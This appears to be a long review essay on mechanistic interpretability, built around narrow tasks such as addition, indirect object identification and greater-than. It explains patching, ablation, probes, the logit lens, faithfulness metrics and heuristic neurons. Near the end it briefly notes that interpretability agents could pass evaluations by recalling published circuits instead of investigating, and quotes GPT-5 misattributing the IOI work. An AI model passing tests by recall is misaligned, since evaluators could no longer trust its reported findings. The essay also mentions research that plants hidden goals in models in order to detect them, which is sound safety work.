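# Narrow algorithmic tasks as a way into interpreting large neural networks

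## Narrow tasks and the tools for looking inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the parts of a trained neural network turn an input into an output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A researcher can print every number in the network and follow every multiplication. But an automatic training process set those numbers, and a large network has billions of them, so nobody knows in advance what any one of them is for. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that researchers fail to predict many of a language model's abilities even when they know its architecture, training data and training objective.

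Much of this research begins with narrow tasks, whose inputs a researcher can list or generate by rule and whose correct answers are short, unique and checkable. Adding two numbers is a narrow task, and so is listing the legal moves in an Othello position, because the rules of the game determine the list. Summarising a news article is not, because nobody can list all possible articles and one article can have many good summaries. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions with known answers, generated from every pair of one-digit and two-digit numbers.

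### Two uses of a narrow task

Researchers use such tasks in two different ways. One is to train a small network only on the task. The training data contains only sums, for example, or only sequences of legal moves, so any structure the network develops serves that task.

The other is to give the task as a question to a general language model, trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) did this in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asking GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, questions of the form "How much is 11 plus 7?". Whatever GPT-J uses for addition sits among what it uses for grammar, facts and everything else it learned from text, and some parts may serve several purposes. A procedure found in a small, specialised network may therefore be absent from a general one.

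The second use also requires that the model can do the task. Mueller and colleagues measured this for four models released between 2019 and 2024. Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of the additions right, Gemma-2 2B got 65%, and GPT-2 Small, the subject of much earlier interpretability work, got none. Some studies keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, which removes noise but limits the explanation to how the model succeeds. The wording of the prompt also matters. Stolfo and colleagues put two solved examples before each question to raise accuracy. Later researchers left them out so that parts of the network that only process the examples would not be mistaken for parts that do arithmetic.

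### What a transformer consists of

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many of the small networks that researchers train on a single task. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Numbers are also represented as tokens. Llama3-8B has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it receives the prompt "226 - 68 =" as four tokens.

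The network turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers in a large model, and then revises these vectors layer by layer. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output.

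The two added terms come from two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the input to another. The network has to produce the answer from the vector at the "=" sign, which at the start holds no information about 226 or 68, so attention heads bring that information to it.

The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time and consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the current state that measures how strongly it switches on for this input, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the product to the stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions, so a researcher can ask what one neuron adds to an answer. The choice of unit greatly affects how many components there are to study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined five models with roughly two to four billion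 parameters each. Each model had 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers combined, but about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. The contributions of the network's components sum approximately to the logits but not to the probabilities, which matters when a researcher chooses how to measure an effect.

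A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that accounts for the network's behaviour on a task. Most of the tools below are used to find or test circuits.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces one component's activity with its activity on a different input. The following example takes its prompts and effect measure from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). The first prompt is "226 - 68 =", with the answer r = 158, and the second is "21 + 17 =", with the answer r′ = 38.

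1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save the activity of every component at every position.
2. Run it on "226 - 68 =" and note the probabilities it gives to 158 and to 38.
3. Run it on "226 - 68 =" again, but at one component and one position, for instance the MLP of layer 20 at the "=" sign, overwrite the activity with the value saved in step 1. Everything downstream then computes from the altered state.
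4. Note the two probabilities again.
5. Repeat for every component and position, and over many pairs of prompts, and average.

If the chosen component carries nothing that matters to the answer, the swap changes little. If it carries something essential, 158 loses probability, and 38 may gain some. The effect measure combines the two changes:

E = ½ [ (P∗(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P∗(r)) / P∗(r) ]

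Here P is a probability before the patch and P∗ is the probability after it. For example, suppose the patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The first fraction is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4, the second is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and E is half their sum, 2.5. E is 0 if the patch changes neither probability.

An answer that starts from a tiny probability can dominate this measure. In the example, the right answer lost 40 percentage points and contributed 1 to the sum, while the wrong answer gained 4 points and contributed 4, because both fractions are ratios minus one (0.8 is twice 0.4, and 0.05 is five times 0.01). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure the difference between the two answers' logits, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending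 on the starting probability. On the invented numbers, this difference falls from about 4.4 to about 2.1. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure or the way of altering the input could lead to disparate results, although Stolfo and colleagues, who devised the measure above, reached the same conclusions when they switched to log probabilities.

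How much a patch can reveal depends on how the two prompts differ. "226 - 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" differ in both numbers and in the operation, so a large effect means only that the component carries information about the numbers, the operation, or both. To separate these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues used some pairs in which only the operands changed, some in which only the operation changed, and some in which the operands changed but the answer stayed the same, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, the MLPs around layer 20 had a strong effect at the final position when the answers differed and a much weaker one when the answers matched. The attention layers showed no such drop. This suggests that these MLPs carry information about the result, while attention carries the operands.

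Spoiling a good run, as in the steps above, tests whether a component is necessary. Researchers can also copy activity from the good run into the bad one, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that each test can find components the other misses. If an output needs both of two heads, spoiling either one breaks it, so the necessity test finds both. The same test misses both heads if either is enough alone, because spoiling one changes nothing. Some real networks come close to this second case because they contain backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. In one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the test showed only about 30% of the component's actual importance.

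### Ablation, probes and the logit lens

Ablation disables a component to see what the network can no longer do. The crude form sets the component's activity to zero, an arbitrary value that may never have occurred in training, so performance may drop only because the value is unusual. Mean ablation instead sets the activity to its average over many prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that this removes the information that varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. After averaging over arithmetic questions, for example, a component no longer carries the number 226 but may still carry the information that the prompt is about arithmetic. The average can also be an unnatural value. If a component's activity is spread evenly around a circle, the average is the circle's centre, a value the activity never takes.

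Ablation can show that performance depends on a component, but not what the component computes or whether it serves this task in particular. Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are task-specific by ablating the circuit for each of six tasks, including addition, and measuring the damage to all six. When circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and were found with one of the paper's two methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, but the same neurons rarely recurred from one example of a task to the next. These results cast serious doubt on any claim, based on ablation alone, to have found "the addition circuit" of a general model.

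A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. For example, to find out where the answer to a subtraction becomes available, a researcher can save the network's state at the "=" sign after each layer, train a separate probe on each layer's states to predict the answer, and check at which layer the probes start to succeed on new questions. Success means that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not necessarily that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews evidence that probes have recovered properties of the input that were of no use for the task the network was trained on.

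A probe may also learn the task by itself. One check is to retrain it on randomly shuffled labels. If it still does well, it is memorising its training examples, and its success with the true labels is weak evidence about the network. Probes that can only draw straight boundaries tend to pass this check more easily than complex ones, which is one reason researchers favour them. Showing that the network uses the information, and doesn't just contain it, takes an intervention, such as changing the information in the state and checking whether the output changes to match.

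The logit lens shows what a network would output if it stopped at a middle layer. It passes the state after that layer through the output step that normally follows only the last layer, and it needs no training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2. For a text that contained "GPT-3, an aut", the leading continuation was "oreceptor" at middle layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones. Researchers also apply the lens to the fixed vector that an MLP neuron adds, to list the tokens the neuron promotes.

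The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, which is not true in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21, while a version with a trained translation step for each layer does produce interpretable output earlier. Nonsense from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet computed an answer at that layer. The lens also shows only what looks like a candidate for the next token, so it can miss an intermediate result, such as a carried 1, that is present in the state. Like a probe, it reveals a correlation, so causal claims still need patching or ablation.

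### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they want to know how much of the behaviour it explains. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how well the remainder does the task. Faithfulness puts the result on a scale:

faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

Each term is a score on the task, such as the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than a network with every component ablated, and 1 means it matches the full model. If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated one 0.4 and the circuit 0.94 (invented numbers again), faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.4), or 0.9.

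Now suppose that the fully ablated model had scored 0.9. The same circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.4, and a small change in any of the scores would change that figure a lot, because the denominator is close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a case with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which the two reference scores were nearly equal and the estimate of faithfulness was uncertain by roughly 122 percentage points.

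A high figure can also be misleading, because some components work against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out can match or beat the full model while explaining only part of what it does. Mueller and colleagues object that researchers use one word for two aims, finding the parts that help and finding all the parts that matter, and they propose a separate measure for each.

The figure also depends on what the researchers ablated. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, and that seemingly minor changes considerably altered the scores of known circuits. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for example, the circuit test ablates only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and leaves the attention heads and earlier MLPs intact, while the "all ablated" reference removes those too. The resulting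 number fairly measures how much the chosen late neurons preserve when the first half of the network is working, but it is not comparable to a figure from a study that ablated the first half as well.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. It took a third study to establish that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

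### Memorisation, heuristic and algorithm

The tools find parts of a network and measure their effects. Researchers mostly argue about what kind of computation those parts carry out, and for addition there are three main candidates.

A network that memorises addition stores a table of sums. It has one entry for 46 + 38 = 84 and another for 46 + 39 = 85, and it can't use the first to work out the second. The table gives exact answers, but only for the sums it contains. It also grows quickly, since all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 take 10,000 entries and all pairs from 0 to 999 take a million.

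A heuristic is a simple local rule that fires on a pattern in the input and favours certain answers, but can't determine the answer on its own. "Both operands are even, so the result is even" is a heuristic. It applies to a quarter of all sums, including many that were not in the training data, but it rules out only half of all numbers. Several heuristics together can single out one answer. The table below is an invented example for 46 + 38, in which each rule that fires adds 1 to the logit of every answer it favours.

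| Rule that fires for 46 + 38 | 74 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operands even: favour even numbers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One operand in the 40s, one in the 30s: favour 70 to 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digits 6 and 8: favour numbers ending in 4 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
| 45 or more plus 35 or more, in those same ranges: favour 80 to 88 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
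| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The correct answer wins by one point. No single rule produced it, and the order of the rules does not matter. If one rule had failed to fire, the result could have been a tie or a near miss such as 74. A bag of heuristics is a large collection of such rules whose contributions add up to the answer.

In a network, an algorithm is a procedure that a person can describe in a few steps and that gives the right answer across the whole range of inputs. Column addition is a familiar example. To add 46 and 38, we add the last digits (6 + 8 = 14), write 4 and carry 1, then add the next digits and the carry (4 + 3 + 1 = 8) to get 84. The order matters because the second step uses the carry from the first. The same few steps work for numbers of any length.

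Accuracy alone is not enough to tell these apart, because a large enough table or a rich enough set of rules can get every sum in a limited range right. The boundaries are also not always sharp. The last rule in the table performs part of a carry, and researchers disagree about whether heuristics and algorithms can be cleanly separated. The input format may also favour one method over another. Column addition needs separate digits, which a model does not receive when 226 is a single token. Nikankin and colleagues therefore caution that models which split numbers into single digits might compute sums differently from the ones they studied.

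## The case for starting with narrow tasks

Mechanistic interpretability tools can give misleading results in many ways. Researchers can catch more of these errors on a narrow task, because they know every right answer and can generate as many new questions as they need to test an explanation.

Neel Nanda, who later worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in late 2022 for using such tasks to study both small networks and real language models. He called the study of small networks trained only on an algorithmic task "interpretability on easy mode". Such a network is tiny and does one thing, and the researcher knows exactly what the data contain and what the best solution is. The next step was to look for circuits in a real language model, which nobody had designed to be easy to interpret. Nanda counted perhaps three published examples of well-understood circuits in language models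 and wanted at least 20.

### Four criteria for a tractable task

Nanda recommended that people looking for a circuit in a language model choose a task that is roughly algorithmic, has a one-token answer, offers two natural candidates (one right and one wrong), and involves a pattern common in the training data. His example was indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", who receives the drink, rather than "John".

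A task is roughly algorithmic if a short program could solve it. For IOI, the program would list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Such a program gives the researcher a first hypothesis about how the network works and a list of intermediate results to look for, such as a signal that "John" is a repeat. The hypothesis can be wrong, since a network may reach the same answers in another way.

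The one-token rule matters because a language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If an answer takes two tokens, the model predicts the second from an input that already contains the first, which may be much easier and may use different components. Two candidate answers might also begin with the same token, and then the first prediction would not distinguish them. With a one-token answer, the whole computation happens in a single pass and ends in a single set of logits.

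Having two candidates lets the researcher subtract one logit from the other. Much of what raises the logit of "Mary" has nothing to do with working out who receives the drink. Some components may raise the logits of names in general because a name is likely to come next. If such a component adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", the difference between them stays the same. Nanda gave the example of a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the Colosseum in Rome. Subtracting the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris" cancels out whatever favours European capitals in general. The two prompts also make a good pair for activation patching, because the right answer to each is the wrong answer to the other.

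The last criterion is that the task should involve a pattern that is common in the training data. Training rewards accurate prediction of common patterns, so the network is more likely to have parameters for them, and researchers are more likely to find something.

Meeting all four criteria does not guarantee that the model is doing the task the researcher has in mind. GPT-2 correctly completes a sentence about the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue with "French", but it could do so just by associating French-sounding names with the word "French". Nanda therefore advised people to vary the prompts, look for inputs on which the model fails, and rule out boring explanations before looking for a circuit.

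Researchers still choose tasks this way. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses simple, unambiguous tasks to test models trained on Python code. In each task, the model must choose between two completions.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind IOI in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

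Success rates on IOI depend on the prompts and on what counts as success. Mueller and colleagues had the same model generate answers freely on their own set of prompts, and it got 92% right. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study that required both failures and successes, it got 79.7%.

The procedure that Wang and colleagues had in mind has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
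2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups, and three of the groups correspond roughly to these steps.

| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and signal a repeat |
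| Induction heads | Send the same signal by another route, which uses the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are switched off |

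Wang and colleagues found the groups by working backwards from the output with path patching, a finer form of activation patching. Ordinary patching overwrites a component's activity for everything downstream, while path patching overwrites only what the component sends along a chosen route, so it can show whether a head acts on the logits directly or by influencing a later head. They took the replacement activity from sentences of the same grammatical form with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

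The researchers first searched for heads that act directly on the output and found three name movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads attended mostly to "Mary". To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

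The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched what these heads send to the name movers, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", where the duplicate token heads and induction heads have left their signal. They mostly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself, much as a pointer in a computer program gives the location of a value. Patching in activity with the wrong position for the first "John" caused at least 88% of the damage that patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing the repeated name and keeping its position caused less than 8%.

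Researchers already knew about induction heads from tiny two-layer transformers. If a text contains "Neel Nanda" and later "Neel" again, an induction head at the second "Neel" looks back at the token that followed the first one and promotes "Nanda", which helps the model continue repeated text. In IOI the heads also look back from the second "John" to the token after the first, but the circuit uses the result to locate the repeated name. Nanda thought the IOI circuit would have been much harder to understand without the earlier work. The example supports the argument that parts found once will turn up again and save effort, but it also shows that what a head usually does may not be what it does in a new circuit.

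When the researchers switched off all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They had expected the model to fail. They call eight of these other heads backup name movers, and suggest that they arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

### How well the IOI explanation holds up

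The 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was ablated. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored at least as well on this measure, so Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both performing about equally well. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed a random set of heads or a whole group. But when they searched for the sets that would do worst, they found some that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit is missing something that the model can use.

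The explanation also covers only attention. Switching off any one MLP after the first did little harm, but switching off all of them made the model unable to do the task. The study did not determine their role.

The three-step procedure led to a prediction about new prompts. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. It did so only 0.4% of the time when the added sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. I think the result is good evidence for the outline of the procedure but weak evidence for the details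 of the 26 heads.

### Greater-than

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied the same model on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. Because the set of right answers is exact, the researchers could score the model by adding up the probabilities of all later years and subtracting those of all the others. This score averaged 81.7%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. They left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2 normally represents as one token, so it would never produce "17" followed by "00".

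To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the start year with one ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 should then favour years after 01, including many that are wrong for the original prompt. They found a handful of attention heads, which carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLPs, which raise the logits of later years. With most of the rest of the model running on the 01 prompts, this circuit still scored 72.7%. The IOI study had concentrated on attention heads, but here the MLPs do most of the computation. No single neuron in the MLP they examined most closely computes "greater than", though the summed contributions of its ten most important neurons come fairly close.

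The same circuit also handled a prompt about a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", which fits the argument that circuit components recur across tasks. When the prompt gave the year something ended and asked for the year it started, GPT-2 used the same components and wrongly favoured later years. On "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, the model did not use it and repeated 32 instead. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability. They could tell how far it generalised and where it failed only because each new prompt had a known set of right answers.

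### Testing methods against known answers

If two interpretability methods pick out different parts of a network, it can be hard to tell which is right. Nanda argued that well-understood circuits can help. Methods such as probing are easier to apply to large models than a full circuit analysis, but they reveal less about the mechanism. Trying them first on a circuit that researchers already understand shows what they find and what they miss. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the greater-than task in this way to test cross-layer transcoders, which break the computation of a model's MLPs into simpler features. The company chose the task because earlier work had already described a circuit for it that relies heavily on MLPs.

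The benchmark MIB applies the idea to many methods at once. Mueller and colleagues chose two of its four tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, because researchers had already studied them extensively. The other two, which had been studied less, are a very simple multiple-choice test, in which the prompt states that a box is brown and then asks for its colour, and a set of about 7,500 school science questions. They were included because a field that always uses the same tasks may end up with methods that work only on those tasks. For the same reason, the final IOI test uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

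Testing a method only on GPT-2 Small, the field's favourite model, can hide its problems. Edge activation patching measures the effect of each connection between components directly, which takes a lot of computation, while other methods only estimate it. MIB scores a method by how far its circuits, at a range of sizes, depart from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, edge activation patching scored 0.02, better than any other method. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, while one of the faster estimation methods scored 0.03 on both models. Random circuits scored about 0.7. Mueller and colleagues suggest that edge activation patching did poorly on Qwen because its long running time forced them to use fewer examples.

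MIB also tests methods for finding a particular intermediate quantity inside a network. In the multiple-choice tasks, one such quantity is the position of the correct option in the list. A method proposes which features of the network's state hold this position. The test then copies those features from a run where the correct option is, say, third into a run where it is first. If the method has found the right features, the model should choose the third option in the second run.

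Sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the field's most popular tools, are separate networks that rewrite a model's state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has one clear meaning. On the easier science questions in Gemma-2 2B, swapping sparse autoencoder features gave the expected answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 63% for swapping plain dimensions of the state and 76% for a method trained specifically to find the quantity. On the other tasks where Mueller and colleagues made the comparison, the autoencoder features did about as well as plain dimensions or worse. This is a strong argument for test beds, because the features can look meaningful to a person and still fail to pick out what the model uses.

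Addition gave a less clear result. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If a model adds by carrying a 1, copying its internal value for the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2 these swaps worked no better than chance, and in Llama-3.1 they showed only faint signs of working. Either the methods failed to find the carry or the models do not add by carrying, and knowing the correct sum is not enough to determine which.

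To get around this, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to perform IOI using a circuit they had specified, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best method scored 0.81 and edge activation patching scored 0.28. Such a network gives the firmest test of a method, though it may differ from networks that learned the task from ordinary text.

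A research competition has since adopted the benchmark, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes. But famous circuits are becoming less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent could pass by recalling published findings without investigating anything. In an answer included in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 lists the main groups of heads in the IOI circuit and gives the locations of some heads, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

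### Shrinking a puzzle

Nanda's other argument was that narrow tasks can help explain puzzling behaviour in neural networks generally. His example was grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to get new ones right. He had studied it in a network trained on modular addition, and he recommended the same strategy for other puzzles:

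1. Find the simplest setting that still shows the behaviour and is complex enough to be interesting.
2. Take the resulting network apart in as much detail as possible.
3. Decide which findings should hold elsewhere, and if possible turn them into automatic tests for the same circuit in other networks.
4. Check them on other cases, such as larger models, different tasks, earlier stages of training, or networks that started from different random values.

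The first step, choosing a setting to study, is harder than it looks because a setting that is too simple may lose whatever caused the behaviour, while one that is too complex is no easier to understand than the original. Nanda advised checking whether the next smaller network can also do the task and, if so, studying that one.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, because without it the researcher has explained only a toy model. Nanda expected some broader insights from his modular addition network to apply to other problems, but not its particular mathematics. Induction heads are a better example of the strategy working. Researchers first understood them in two-layer networks without MLPs and then found them in every language model they examined, including one with 13 billion parameters.

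Wang and colleagues make a similar case for IOI by comparing it to a model organism in biology, a species that scientists study closely because much of what they learn applies to other species. Their first look at a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, gave mixed results. A small set of heads again acts directly on the output, but some of those heads attend to neither name.

### The charge of cherry-picking

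Nanda said he learned a lot from the IOI study, though he acknowledged that people might not care how a model with only about 100 million parameters does a hand-picked task. The study had shown that networks contain backup components and reuse existing ones for new purposes, and it had produced better tools, including path patching. He agreed that researchers ultimately want to solve less cherry-picked problems, but he thought people new to the field should build their skills on problems they were likely to solve.

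This is a good defence of narrow tasks as a place to learn. But we can't infer from it how often less convenient behaviour has a circuit as tidy as this one, because the criteria favour tasks that are likely to have tidy circuits. Nanda also wrote that he was less excited about algorithmic problems in general than about some other directions, such as studying real language models. He recommended algorithmic problems mainly as a place to start.

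Nanda moved further away in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), announcing that his team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. One of the obstacles he lists is self-repair, the same kind of compensation that the backup name movers had shown in GPT-2 Small. In that respect the small case was a good guide to larger ones, although the lesson was discouraging. The team still wants tasks with checkable results, but prefers ones closer to safety problems in modern models. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

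Other researchers still want to understand small cases completely. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), points to progress since the IOI study, whose circuit used more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not explain the MLPs. His team's weight-sparse models, in which training sets most parameters to zero, handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The two results are not fully comparable, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one.

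*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of far smaller networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC requires an explanation of a network to let someone estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, without simply running it on examples. For a 10-parameter network that handles lists of two numbers, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter network too.

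They have not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that several of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest when one recent number is left out. Using this idea, they built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. ARC argues that anyone hoping to fully understand a language model with billions of parameters will probably first have to find networks of this size easy to understand.

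## The view that narrow tasks expose many small heuristics

On one reading of the evidence, a language model does arithmetic with many small rules, each too weak to determine the answer alone. Researchers can look for these rules because an arithmetic task lets them list every input. If both operands run from 0 to 300, for example, a researcher can give a model all 90,601 possible additions, record how strongly one neuron activates for each, and plot the results on a grid with one operand on each axis. A neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to an even first operand appears as stripes.

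A researcher can also use such a map to check a guess about what the neuron responds to. The guess "sums between 150 and 180" defines an exact set of additions, so the researcher can count how many of the neuron's strongest responses fall in that set.

Nikankin and colleagues worked this way in the main study behind this view, which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

### From a whole model to 200 neurons per layer

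The study covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division in four models. None of the models had extra training on arithmetic, and their accuracy differs greatly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for operands from 0 to 300.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
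| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

Half of the division questions have the answer 0, which flatters the two weaker models.

Nikankin and colleagues began by using activation patching to find a circuit in Llama3-8B, made up of the MLP layers and a few attention heads. Its faithfulness averages 0.96 over the four operations. Multiplication needs 20 heads to reach 0.90, while six are enough for each of the other operations. Three heads are used in all four operations, and each copies either the first operand, the operator or the second operand to the "=" sign. Blocking earlier attention to those tokens did not hurt performance, so each head seems to carry information only about the token it copies. The two operands are therefore brought together at the "=" sign, and the MLPs after that point have to do the arithmetic.

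Probes gave the same location. They could identify the right answer among 1,000 candidates only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

Within those later layers, very few neurons have a large effect when patched one at a time. When the researchers kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer (about 1.5% of the total, or 3,200 neurons for each operation) and fixed the others at their averages, the circuit still had high faithfulness. The sets for two operations overlap by only 54% on average (shared neurons as a fraction of all neurons in either set), so the study treats each operation as a separate circuit.

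This analysis assumes that single neurons are sensible units to study. Many researchers have doubted this because a network can spread one meaningful quantity over many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on a grammar task in which Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons are therefore a more reasonable unit than many had thought, although this evidence comes from grammar rather than arithmetic.

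### What a heuristic neuron does

Nikankin and colleagues describe each neuron as having a key and a value. The key is the set of weights that determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The map of a neuron's activity shows which inputs its key responds to, and the logit lens shows which numbers its value promotes.

One neuron in layer 24, for example, activates for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its value raises the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers call this a direct heuristic, because the neuron responds to both operands together and promotes likely answers. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand. A neuron in layer 16 activates when either number in an addition is small, but the numbers its value promotes most include 922, 169 and 322, which are not useful answers.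 The researchers think such neurons provide information that later layers use. If so, the heuristics are partly ordered, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

By looking through many maps, the researchers arrived at five types of heuristic.

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in a certain interval | In addition, results from 240 to 270; promotes 254, 255 and 253 most |
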